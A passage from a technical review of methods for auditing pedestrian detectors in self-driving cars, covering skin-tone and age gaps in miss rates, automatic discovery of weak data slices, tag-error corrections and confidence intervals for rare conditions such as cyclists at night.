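| Women minus men | 0.1 points | 3.5 points | 0.1 points | 3.4 points |
| Dark skin minus light skin | 7.1 points | 9.7 points | −0.2 points | −3.2 points |

The early claim had already spread by then. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, a news release about the first version, reported that the bias against dark-skinned pedestrians increased significantly in low light. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), an entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, treated the finding as a credible risk of harm. The later version does not support the skin-tone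 result that both describe.

The later average gap in miss rates between light-skinned and dark-skinned people is only 0.4 points, mainly because opposite differences among the detectors cancel out. All four general detectors missed a higher share of light-skinned people, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, while three of the four pedestrian-only detectors missed a higher share of dark-skinned people, by 1.4 to 3.4 points.

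### The 2019 audit and its hundred pedestrians

The idea that detectors work less well for dark-skinned pedestrians goes back to Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). They sorted pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker groups with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. They labelled only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller ones. Their training set has 3,513 skin-tone labels, the same number as Li and colleagues' audit, which probably reused them. If so, neither audit can show whether skin tone affects the detection of distant pedestrians.

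Wilson and colleagues tested eight detectors trained on COCO, a general photo collection. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, average precision was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. At the stricter threshold of 0.75, it was 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors apparently found both groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people.

Labelling conventions may account for part of the gap. COCO's "person" boxes generally exclude umbrellas and suitcases, while BDD100K's often include them. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the detectors on BDD100K instead of COCO, its gap at the stricter threshold fell from 9.5 to 6.3 points.

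Wilson and colleagues stressed that their validation set was small, with 387 lighter-skinned people and 100 darker-skinned people. By their conservative formula, the margin of error is √(ln(1/0.05)/n), or about 17 points for 100 people. They estimated that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. All eight detectors had higher overall AP for the lighter-skinned group, but they were tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than matching results from eight separate samples would be.

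Wilson and colleagues also tested whether occlusion or time of day explained the gap. Removing partly hidden people widened the gap at the stricter threshold from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion did not explain it. A gap of similar size appeared in the daytime images alone. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, but the night images included only 15 of them.

### Twenty-one candidate causes

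In *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich examined 21 factors that might cause a detector to miss a pedestrian, including distance, occlusion, fog, contrast and the height of the person's bounding box. They invented four of these factors. One measures crowding by adding up how much other people's boxes overlap with the person's own. Another, boundary edge strength, measures how sharply brightness changes along a person's outline, and is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building.

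The researchers trained six networks on a simulated dataset of more than 200,000 samples, and five of them also on CityPersons, which is much smaller. They then plotted recall against each factor for only those pedestrians within 50 metres.

Recall may drop at one end of such a plot because the condition is hard or because the network has seen too few examples of it. To tell which, Bayzidi and colleagues compared each recall curve with a histogram of how common each value was in the data. They accepted a factor as limiting only if recall changed strongly with it and did not simply follow the histogram. Nine factors met both criteria: occlusion, distance, box height, crowding, fog, road wetness and three measures of edge strength. Occlusion had the strongest effect. They judged the plots partly by eye, and accepted boundary edge strength even though its overall correlation with recall was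 low.

Bayzidi and colleagues rejected brightness and contrast as factors, but CityPersons contains only daytime images, and the simulated data are labelled only as day, low sun or medium sun. The test therefore compared bright and dull daytime scenes. It gives little evidence about detection in the dark and need not contradict the large day-night gaps in other tests. Bayzidi and colleagues also advise against ruling out the rejected factors until someone has tested them on better-balanced data.

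Bayzidi and colleagues' method does not separate factors that occur together. A person's height in pixels is inversely proportional to distance, so distance and box height largely measure the same thing. People in crowds tend to hide one another, so some of the apparent effect of crowding may be due to occlusion. The researchers acknowledge that one image can contain several factors, and respond by studying each factor over the whole dataset. That averages out coincidences in single images, but if crowded people are usually hidden, adding more images will not separate the two effects. A fairer test of crowding would compare crowded and isolated people who are equally visible and far away.

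### Comparing people at equal size and distance

In *ICON²*, Sudhakar, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) criticise audits that rely on raw performance gaps between groups, such as Wilson and colleagues'. The criticism is only partly fair, since Wilson and colleagues did check occlusion and time of day. Sudhakar and colleagues' method makes such checks systematic. They demonstrated it on BDD100K images from New York, divided into three groups by neighbourhood median income.

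For each possible cause of the differences between income groups, such as object size, the researchers first calculated the detector's average precision (AP) at each level (small, medium and large). They weighted these scores by the share of each level in each income group to estimate what AP each group would have if the groups differed only in their mix of sizes. They then compared only objects of the same size and measured how much of the variation between income groups remained. They also calculated precision as if every group contained the same number of objects, to keep AP comparable between groups with many objects and groups with few.

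Sudhakar and colleagues found that average precision (AP) for cars was 48.7% in low-income areas and 53.2% in high-income ones. Comparing cars of equal size halved the standard deviation between income groups, from 2.4 points to 1.2. For pedestrians, AP was 38.6% in low-income areas but only 29.7% in high-income ones. Holding occlusion fixed reduced the standard deviation only from 4.8 points to 4.5, and holding size fixed raised it to 5.9. Size therefore explains much of the gap for cars but none of it for pedestrians, though smaller subsets also make the scores noisier. AP varied most between income groups for bicycles, but there were too few bicycles to analyse further. The researchers held only one factor fixed at a time because combinations left too little data.

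The age gap needs the same check. Li and colleagues attribute it to size because they found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. This explanation is plausible, but the finding does not show that size accounts for the whole gap. Suppose a detector misses 50% of small pedestrians and 10% of large ones, whatever their age. If 60% of the children and 20% of the adults in a test set are small, it misses 34% of children and 18% of adults, a 16-point gap caused by size alone. If it also missed more children than adults within each size band, something besides size would be contributing, such as a lack of children in the training data.

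Li and colleagues released their labels, so other researchers could run this comparison by sorting the boxes into height bands. Four equal bands would each contain about 130 children by day but only about 18 at night, too few to measure any but the largest differences.

Comparing how often a detector misses children and adults at the same image size measures something different from comparing them at the same distance, because children are shorter. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 metres tall and 30 metres away appears 40 pixels high. An adult 1.8 metres tall appears 60 pixels high at that distance and 40 pixels high at 45 metres. Matching by image size therefore compares nearby children with more distant adults, which helps an engineer decide whether to collect more pictures of children or use a sharper camera. Matching by distance shows how much more often the car would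 miss a child than an adult standing in the same place.

### Acting on a gap with an unknown cause

Faster R-CNN missed 26% of the children in Li and colleagues' images and 5% of the adults. This gap matters even if it comes entirely from size and the detector has no problem with children as such, because a car will not brake for a child it has not detected.

A detector that found everyone at least 40 pixels high and nobody smaller would have no age gap at equal pixel height. With the camera above, it would first find the adult at 45 metres and the child at 30. A car with the Uber SUV's stopping distance of about 41 metres could then stop for the adult but not for the child.

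Engineers can sometimes reduce a gap in accuracy between groups before they know its cause. Wilson and colleagues trained a detector with errors on darker-skinned people weighted three times as heavily as usual. AP at the stricter threshold rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people. The test set was small, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but detection appears to have improved for both groups.

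A raw gap in miss rates depends on the mix of people in the test set, as the day-night comparisons showed. On a street where children mostly cross close to the car and only 20% are small in the image, the hypothetical detector that misses half of small pedestrians would miss 18% of children instead of 34%. Developers who move a car to a new operational design domain therefore need miss rates by size or distance as well as the overall rate for children.

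## Searching for weak slices when the data carry no labels for them

For the audits of children and adults, people labelled thousands of pedestrians by hand, which is slow and limits an audit to a few properties. Slice discovery methods automatically search a test set for coherent groups of images or objects on which a model's error rate is high. Some methods first tag every object with properties that an engineer has listed, such as "dark clothing", and then search for combinations of tags with high error rates. Others look for clusters of similar errors and leave the engineer to work out what each cluster has in common.

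### Slices written as code

Before software could tag images reliably, a developer without labels could write a short program to pick out each slice. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) calls these programs slicing functions. In one of its examples, a developer notices that a self-driving car is not detecting cyclists at night. One function separates night from day by pixel brightness, and another runs an existing detector to look for a bicycle, with or without a rider. If that detector misses bicycles in the dark, the slice will leave out many of the cyclists the developer most needs to examine.

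Chen and colleagues used slicing functions to train a network as well as test it. The network has a shared part that processes every image and a small module for each slice. Each module estimates whether an image belongs to its slice and learns to make predictions using only that slice's images. The network then combines the modules, giving more weight to a module when its predictions are confident and the image probably belongs to its slice. The slicing functions run only during training, so a slow one does not delay the car's perception.

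They tested this on CyDet, a self-driving video dataset, where the task was to decide whether each frame contained a cyclist. They defined the slices by the objects an off-the-shelf detector found in each frame, such as a bus, a bench or a traffic light. Averaged over five runs, the overall F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 39.4 to 40.9. That gain is much smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were 5.4 and 3.9 points. F1 rose by 2.3 points on the average slice and by 15.6 on the most improved one. All the test frames came from a single clip, and no slice was based on lighting, so cyclists at night remained a hypothetical example.

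### Tagging pedestrians with an image–text model

Writing a function for every property takes too long when a safety case lists dozens of them. Gannamaneni and colleagues developed the Systematic Weakness Detector at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. It instead uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An engineer supplies a test set with annotated boxes, the detector's results, and a list of ODD dimensions with their possible values, such as age (young or adult).

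The software first cuts each annotated pedestrian out of the image, so that the tags describe the person and not the street. It pads the crop to a square to preserve the person's proportions. CLIP then converts the crop into a vector, a list of numbers, and does the same with a short text for each value of a dimension. Matching images and texts have similar vectors, so the software tags the crop with the value whose text vector is closest. The result is a table with one row per pedestrian, a column for each dimension and a column showing whether the detector missed the person.

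For BDD100K, CLIP tagged gender, skin colour, age, clothing colour and blur. Occlusion came from the dataset's own labels, and size from the area of the bounding box. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians with small boxes, partly because neither CLIP nor human annotators can tag them reliably. They also feared that size would dominate the search and hide other weaknesses, and considered small pedestrians less relevant to safety because most are farther away. The last argument is weak for children, who look small even when they are close.

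### Ranking the combinations with SliceLine

To search the table, the detector uses SliceLine, an algorithm that Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021 for data that already have labelled columns. It examines every slice defined by a single tag, then every pair of tags, and so on up to a set limit. Each slice S of the dataset D receives a score:

score(S) = α × (e_S − e_D)/e_D − (1 − α) × (|D| − |S|)/|S|

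Here e_S and e_D are the error rates on the slice and on the whole dataset, and |S| and |D| are the numbers of objects in each. The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate relative to the average, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets the balance between the two. Gannamaneni and colleagues used the default α of 0.95, set a minimum slice size of 1% of the data, and combined at most two dimensions. For BDD100K, they kept only slices with at least 1.5 times the average error rate.

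The invented test set of 10,000 road users shows how these settings treat a rare slice. Its overall error rate is 6.44%.

| Slice | Road users | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at night | 640 | 21.9% | 1.55 |
| Pedestrians at night | 600 | 20.0% | 1.22 |
| All cyclists | 400 | 18.5% | 0.58 |
| Cyclists by day | 360 | 15.0% | −0.08 |
| Cyclists at night | 40 | 50.0% | −6.02 |

SliceLine would rank the night slice first and cyclists at night last, although cyclists at night have by far the highest error rate. That slice would also fall below the minimum size, which is 100 road users here. Raising α to 0.99 and lowering the minimum would put cyclists at night first, with a score of 4.21 against 2.23 for everyone at night. The default settings help engineers avoid pursuing chance results in tiny groups, but a search that uses them will not reliably find a rare and dangerous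 slice.

### Correcting for wrong tags

CLIP tags some images wrongly, which makes slices look more alike than they are. Suppose that 80% of "night" tags and 95% of "not night" tags are right, and that the detector misses 30% of the people tagged "night" and 12% of the others. One in five people tagged "night" was in daylight, so 30% understates how often the detector misses people at night.

Let x be the true error rate at night and y the true error rate by day. If the detector's error rate does not depend on whether the tag is right, the observed rates are mixtures of the two:

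- 0.80x + 0.20y = 0.30
- 0.05x + 0.95y = 0.12

Multiplying the first equation by 0.95 and the second by 0.20 gives the same y term in both, 0.19y. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.75x = 0.261, so x = 34.8%. Substituting this back gives y = 10.8%.

In general, if a share p of the "night" tags and a share q of the "not night" tags are right, and the observed error rates are a and b, then:

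x = (q × a − (1 − p) × b)/(p + q − 1)

The denominator in this example is 0.75, which is also the ratio of the observed gap between night and day (18 points) to the true gap (24 points). If p + q equals 1, the tags carry no information about the lighting, and no correction can recover the true rate. The Systematic Weakness Detector discards slices whose denominator is close to zero. To estimate p and q, Gannamaneni and colleagues checked by hand 60 crops for each tag. For pairs of tags, they combined the single-tag figures instead of checking more crops.

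The correction fails if the tagger and the detector tend to make errors on the same people. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pedestrians are tagged "night". With the percentages above, 160 of those tags are right, and 40 of the 800 people tagged "not night" were in the dark, so 200 people were in the dark in total. The detector misses 60 of the people tagged "night" and 96 of those tagged "not night".

Suppose the 40 people wrongly tagged "not night" are so small and dark that the detector misses 28 of them, and that it misses 4 of the 40 daytime pedestrians wrongly tagged "night". It then misses 56 + 28 = 84 of the 200 people in the dark, or 42%, but the formula still gives 34.8%. The formula can also overestimate the night error rate. CLIP might mistake night for day mainly under bright street lamps, where the detector misses only 4 of the 40 people, and day for night mainly in deep shadow, where it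 misses 12 of the 40. The true night error rate would then be (48 + 4)/200, or 26%.

The tags and the detector's results look identical in all these cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to check by hand the people whose tags are wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the tagger's errors and the detector's errors are not always independent. Their full equation includes two terms for this, but the software omits them because estimating them would take too much human effort. In a test on 200,000 simulated records, the correction recovered most of the weak slices that the uncorrected search missed when tags were poor. But the simulated tag errors were random, so the test did not cover cases in which the tagger and the detector fail together.

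For lighting, engineers can avoid the problem by using each recording's time and place, or labels such as BDD100K's, instead of CLIP.

### The weak slices found on BDD100K

Gannamaneni and colleagues ran the search on a publicly available Faster R-CNN detector trained on BDD100K. Their figures imply that about 2,240 pedestrians remained after they removed the small ones, and that the detector missed 5.7% of them. The five highest-ranked slices were:

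| Slice | Pedestrians | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not blurry, partly hidden | 319 | 22.1% |
| Not blurry, dark clothing | 508 | 21.0% |
| Not blurry, adult | 466 | 14.7% |
| Not blurry | 773 | 12.6% |
| Not blurry, male | 582 | 12.6% |

Partly hidden people and people in dark clothes are plausible weak slices. Occlusion had the strongest effect on recall in Bayzidi and colleagues' study of 21 factors, and BDD100K has many night scenes, where dark clothing is hard to see. But "not blurry" appears in all five slices, which is unexpected because a person should be easier to detect in a sharp image than in a blurred one.

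The correction may be responsible. In the hand-checked sample, 48% of the "not blurry" tags and 71% of the "blurry" tags were right. The correction divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, which multiplies any difference between the two groups by about five. The published figures imply that the detector's error rates on people tagged "not blurry" and "blurry" differed by only about 2 points before the correction, and by more than 10 after it. With 60 crops per tag, the denominator has a standard error of about 0.09, almost half its value. The direction of the occlusion and clothing results may well be right, but the error rates in the table are too uncertain to use in a safety argument.

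A result from RailSem19, a dataset of railway scenes, shows the same weakness more plainly. The corrected error rate for young people with dark skin was 100%. But the model's average error rate on the dataset was 64.4%, and the study lists this slice as 46 points worse, which would make it 110%. The formula evidently produced this impossible figure, and the software capped it at 100%.

This search could not have found that the detector misses cyclists at night, because it covered only pedestrians and did not include lighting as a dimension. Adding BDD100K's time-of-day labels to the table would have taken almost no effort.

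### Checking the method against human labels

CelebA contains 202,599 celebrity portraits with human labels for 40 attributes, so researchers can compare the slices found with automatic tags against those found with the human labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested an image classifier on it, and the classifier's first choice was correctly "person" for 94.4% of the portraits. Many of its failures involved hats, probably because it classified the hat instead of the person wearing it.

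For women wearing hats, the true error rate was 69%. The estimate based on CLIP's tags was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people with hats and no beard, the true rate was 51%, but the correction raised the estimate from 33% to 69%. Across the seven highest-ranked slices, the correction reduced the average gap between the estimated and true rates from 16 points to 10, and it overestimated the error rate in six of them.

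Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating a model's error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable when deciding whether a detector is good enough, but when engineers use the ranking to decide which data to collect, an overestimate can divert effort from a slice that needs it more. The ranking was accurate at the top, since the seven slices included the six weakest according to the human labels.

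### Clusters without names

Other methods need no list of dimensions. They represent each image as a vector, called an embedding, and look for regions of the embedding space where errors are common. Spotlight (d'Eon et al., 2022) searches the embeddings of the model under test and returns groups of images without descriptions. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) groups CLIP embeddings with a statistical mixture model and selects phrases that fit each group. Jain et al. (2023) trained a support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier, to separate a model's failures from its successes in CLIP's embedding space. The direction that separates the two is a "failure direction", which they describe using texts with nearby embeddings.

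Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three methods on CelebA and compared each one's top slice with the five weakest slices according to the human labels. They measured overlap as IoU, counting images instead of pixels.

| Method | Images in top slice | Error rate | Overlap with the five slices | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 61.8% | 0.13 to 0.24 | Several, such as "a band photo of a person" |
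| Spotlight | 4,050 | 91.8% | 0.31 to 0.32 | None |
| SVM failure direction | 2,642 | 43.0% | 0.11 to 0.16 | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

All three found groups with very high error rates, but an engineer could act on only one of the descriptions. Domino's slice contained 64% of the classifier's failures, which suggests that it mixed many kinds of error. An engineer who read "a band photo of a person" would not know to collect more pictures of people in hats.

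The overlap figures are less informative than the descriptions. The five reference slices use only the dimensions that Gannamaneni and colleagues chose, so a method that found a real weakness along another dimension would score badly. Differences in size also limit overlap. Domino's slice is about four times as large as the slice of women in hats, so their overlap could not exceed about 0.25 even if Domino's slice contained the other entirely.

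### Do people draw the right conclusion?

A cluster helps an engineer only if someone can describe it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model recognised objects in everyday photographs from COCO, and the study used five kinds, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. For each of 12 slices, every student saw 20 images and described a group on which the model did badly. The slices came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors.

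To check each description, the researchers used CLIP to find other photographs that might fit it, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and ran the model on those. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot and 35% of those based on random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

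How well a description fitted its slice barely predicted whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select misleading examples because their design favours images with errors. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 200 cyclists in red jackets, the same 10% that it misses among all cyclists. A method that returns those 20 images has produced a coherent slice, but someone looking at it could wrongly conclude that red jackets cause misses.

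People also interpret the same images differently. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%.

The study is small, and trains and broccoli are very different from road users at night. The researchers also left 44 of the 180 descriptions out of the correctness figures because they could not find 15 matching images for each. Descriptions of rare groups are the most likely to be excluded for this reason, so the 73% figure may not apply to a group as rare as cyclists at night.

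### Letting a language model propose the dimensions

Newer methods use a language model to suggest what might go wrong, so engineers don't have to write the list themselves and each slice still has a name. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to propose attributes of the object, its background and the whole image, and then to tag every image. (Gannamaneni and colleagues cite the method under its other name, DebugAgent.) The software then searches combinations of tags. It stops adding tags to a slice with fewer than ten examples, since another tag can only make the slice smaller. It also drops slices on which the model being tested does better than on the broader slice they came from.

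HiBug2 found between 2,014 and 4,808 weak slices for each of four detectors on KITTI's cars and pedestrians. A slice counted as weak if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the detector's overall average. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, so replacing one detector with another would leave many of the same weaknesses.

No engineer can investigate thousands of slices, and many may look weak only by chance because they contain few objects. Suppose a detector misses 10% of objects regardless of their tags. About 7% of slices with ten objects would still contain three or more misses, a miss rate at least 20 percentage points above average. Among 3,000 such slices, about 210 would be false alarms.

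Chen, Zhao and Xu also argue that occasional wrong tags hardly matter, because a few misplaced examples do not change a slice's average. This holds for large slices but can fail badly for rare ones. In the invented test set, suppose a tagger recognises all 40 cyclists at night but gives the same tag to 2% of the other 9,960 road users. The slice then has 239 members, only 40 of them cyclists at night, and its error rate falls from 50% to about 14%.

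*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed at Apple, uses whole descriptions, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle partially occluded by a person", instead of combinations of tags. A language model writes some of these from general knowledge and others from captions of the test images. A second model then scores how well each description fits each object, from 0 to 1, based on its relative probabilities for "yes" and "no". The method keeps a description only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors followed no consistent trend.

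To compare methods, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 12,000 images from COCO, KITTI and a set of faces. Three researchers defined 21 detection slices from the errors of several models, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices and those of a related task. A method's score on each known slice is the share of its ten best matches that belong to the slice. GH-ESD averaged 73% and HiBug2 63%. GH-ESD also produced fewer slices, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. A language model classified 74% of GH-ESD's slices as related to a known one, compared with 36% of HiBug2's.

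These results probably overstate how well both methods work. The benchmark replaces every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer, so the methods don't have to separate systematic failures from the scattered errors found in a real test. The judge was also the same language model that wrote GH-ESD's descriptions.

Both studies found that weak slices can guide training. Adding 500 training images selected by HiBug2 raised one KITTI detector's mAP from 65.1% to 68.3%, while adding 500 random images raised it to only 65.5%. Zhang and colleagues raised a detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2% to 33.6% by giving extra weight to images in which a person partly hides a bicycle. Ordinary further training on all the bicycle images reached 28.6%. They did not test reweighting random images, so part of the gain may come from the reweighting and not from the slice.

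### Predefined and discovered slices

A predefined list of slices covers only what its writers thought to include. The engineers at Uber could have listed pedestrians, cyclists and night and still had no slice for a person pushing a bicycle. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no ODD description covers every relevant property. Clustering can find slices that nobody thought of, but the students in the COCO study often disagreed about what the slices showed, and many of their descriptions were wrong.

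In the GH-ESD experiments, descriptions written from general knowledge scored 62% on their own, those drawn from the test images scored 21%, and the two together scored 73%. Known difficulties therefore accounted for most of the combined score, and the images added some that the language model had not anticipated. However, human experts wrote the benchmark's slices, so the comparison favours difficulties that people already recognise.

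Developers can suspect without a search that a detector does badly on cyclists at night. They can define that slice in advance, label it by hand or from recording times, and report its recall regardless of how a discovery algorithm ranks it. Discovery methods are more useful for finding weak slices that developers did not think to define. Before anyone spends money on a slice found this way, an engineer should test its description on new images, chosen without regard to whether the detector got them right.

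Neither approach can make up for missing data. Zhang and colleagues could neither confirm nor reject the description "cars occluded severely by trees", because their images contained too few examples. Cyclists in the dark are far rarer in driving data than cars.

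## A stress test with two night frames: how much data a rare slice needs

A team can examine a detector's errors by hand in only a fraction of its recordings, and a random sample will be mostly ordinary daytime traffic. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, proposes choosing frames by risk instead. The protocol, Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC), ranks recorded frames and reports which dangerous conditions the chosen ones cover. Hüger tried it on 1,000 European driving images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. Night received the second-highest weight of any condition, but the software tagged only two of the images as night.

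### How RISC ranks frames

The protocol starts with a list of dangerous conditions. Hüger asked a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, for 15 to 25 slices that matter for pedestrian detection in German cities, then reviewed the answers and kept six that simple software could tag. Hüger left out pedestrians at crosswalks because the software could not reliably recognise them.

Each slice receives a weight:

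weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1/detectability) × overreliance

Severity is how much harm a miss could cause, exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and detectability is how easily the detector should handle that condition. Overreliance is the danger that a good average leads people to trust the system too much in that condition. Hüger set the weights by judgement.

A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to. For example, a frame with a small pedestrian, a crowd and a person near a vehicle scores 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.23 = 0.46. The protocol also allows an extra term for signs of trouble such as low detector confidence. The software ranks the frames by score and keeps the top 200.

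| Slice | Signal used for tagging | Weight | Frames among the 1,000 | Frames among the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible occlusion by a vehicle | Detected person near or overlapping a detected vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 122 |
| Night or low light | Low brightness, many dark pixels | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | Small box around a detected person | 0.15 | 249 | 166 |
| Glare | Many bright pixels, high contrast | 0.11 | 3 | 0 |
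| Crowd | Number of detected people | 0.08 | 26 | 25 |
| Motion blur | Low sharpness | 0.05 | 100 | 21 |

Hüger gave glare and blur low weights partly because they were less frequent in these 1,000 frames. That is a poor reason, since a condition can be rare in a dataset but common on the road. Hüger also applied it inconsistently, giving night a high weight even though it was rarer than either.

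The last step is coverage-qualified reporting. Engineers publish every result but state which dangerous slices had too few frames to support a conclusion.

### Why failure discovery reached 98.5%

Hüger ran YOLOv8n, a small camera detector, on the top 200 frames, on 200 random frames and on 200 that a simple hand-written rule had picked. The main measure was the critical failure discovery rate, the share of frames that both contain at least one missed pedestrian and belong to at least one risk slice. It was 98.5% for the top 200, 34.0% for the random frames and 35.0% for the hand-written rule.

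Much of this difference follows from the definition of a critical failure. The software gave 634 of the 1,000 frames a risk score of zero, and those frames could not count as critical failures however many pedestrians the detector missed. Only the other 366 could count, so the expected rate in a random draw was at most 36.6%. All of the top 200 frames had scores above zero, so their rate could reach 100%.

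A random draw of 200 frames should contain about 73 with tags, the only ones that can count, and 68 did. That is roughly 93%, compared with 98.5% (197 of 200) in the top-ranked set. Picking 200 frames at random from the 366 with tags would therefore have produced a rate of about 93% without any weights or ranking. The ranking added perhaps 5 points, and even that is uncertain because the random draw may have contained a few more or fewer tagged frames than expected.

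The measure also leaves little room for improvement above 93%, because a single miss makes a frame a failure. The top-ranked frames with small pedestrians averaged 13 labelled pedestrians each. A detector with an independent 90% chance of finding each pedestrian would still miss at least one pedestrian in 75% of frames with 13.

YOLOv8n did far worse than that, missing 95.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames. This was probably in large part because Hüger ran it at an input size of 640 pixels. Zenseact's images are 3,848 pixels wide, so a pedestrian 60 pixels high shrank to about 10. Hüger presents the experiment as a demonstration of the protocol, not a benchmark of the detector.

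The miss rate in the top 200 was lower, at 87.3%, although these were supposed to be the hard frames. This happened because the software tagged occlusion, small pedestrians and crowds from YOLOv8n's own detections, so a frame could enter those slices only if the detector had found somebody in it. If the detector missed the only pedestrian in a sharp daytime image, the frame received no tag and a score of zero, so the protocol as tested ranks some of the detector's most complete failures last.

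Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the detector may fail together, and warns against treating the discovery rate as a measure of general performance. A better test would tag frames using the dataset's human labels or a stronger detector. It would also count misses in every frame, perhaps only missed pedestrians near the car's path, to compare random and risk-based selection fairly.

### The missing night frames

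The top 200 included both night frames, so the ranking worked as Hüger intended. But two frames were too few to report a miss rate for night, and Hüger left the slice out of the detailed results. Hüger states that night and glare remain undercovered and that the results are not comprehensive evidence of safety outside the conditions covered. Many evaluators report an average without mentioning that their data contain almost no night images.

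The shortage of night frames was avoidable. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) reports almost 20,000 night scenes among the dataset's 100,000 frames, so a representative set of 1,000 would contain about 200. Either Hüger's set came mostly from daytime recordings, or the brightness rule missed most of the night frames because street lighting and a long exposure can make a night image fairly bright. Every frame comes with a timestamp and the sun's elevation, and either would have identified night more reliably.

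If the detector had missed someone in both night frames, the 95% confidence interval for the share of night frames with a miss would run from 34% to 100%. Hüger's protocol does not specify how many frames give sufficient coverage. That number depends on what the engineers want to conclude.

### Confidence intervals for small slices

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a recall of p measured on n independent road users, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

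(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If a detector finds 20 of 40 night cyclists, as in the invented test set of 10,000 road users, the interval runs from 35% to 65%. Larger samples narrow it slowly:

| Night cyclists | Found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 40 | 20 | 35% to 65% |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |
| 400 | 200 | 45% to 55% |

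Forty cyclists are enough to detect a large difference in recall. If the detector finds 85% of cyclists by day, an upper limit of 65% on night recall is strong evidence that it does worse at night. The same 40 would be of little use for deciding whether a software update had raised night recall from 50% to 55%.

Detecting a smaller gap requires a much larger sample. The next table shows how many cyclists are needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 0.05 significance level, assuming daytime recall of 85%.

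| True recall at night | Gap | Cyclists needed by day and at night |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 20 points | About 70 each |
| 75% | 10 points | About 250 each |
| 80% | 5 points | About 900 each |

Comparing slices by their measured failure rates alone can be misleading when their sizes differ. *The missing link* (2021), a study of safety arguments for perception software, tested a component on KITTI frames with a car ahead. The estimated failure rate was lower on 67 crowded frames (4.5%) than on 1,479 ordinary ones (5.2%), but the upper bound at 99% confidence was higher for the crowded frames (11.0%) than for the ordinary ones (6.7%).

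Even the 11.0% upper bound is probably too low. It matches a common approximation that works badly when there are few failures, and here there are only three (4.5% of 67 frames). The Wilson formula gives an upper bound of about 16%.

### What a test without misses can support

Suppose a detector finds every cyclist in a night test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses among n independent cyclists is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A test of 300 cyclists without a miss therefore gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. With 40 cyclists, the limit is about 7%.

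To support the same 1% limit, the test needs about 475 cyclists if the detector misses one, and about 630 if it misses two. Engineers should plan for a larger sample than the minimum of 300, because a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of detecting all 300 cyclists.

This kind of evidence cannot confirm failure rates as low as a whole fleet requires. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) uses the same factor of about 3 to calculate how much test data would be needed to show that perception errors cause sufficiently few fatal accidents. Its lowest estimate of the total cost is €1.16 trillion. A night-cyclist slice is still useful because it can show whether a detector misses half of riders or one in a hundred.

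### Twenty frames of one cyclist

The calculations so far assume independent cases, but driving datasets often contain many frames of the same person. A detector that misses a cyclist in dark clothing in one frame will probably miss the same cyclist a tenth of a second later.

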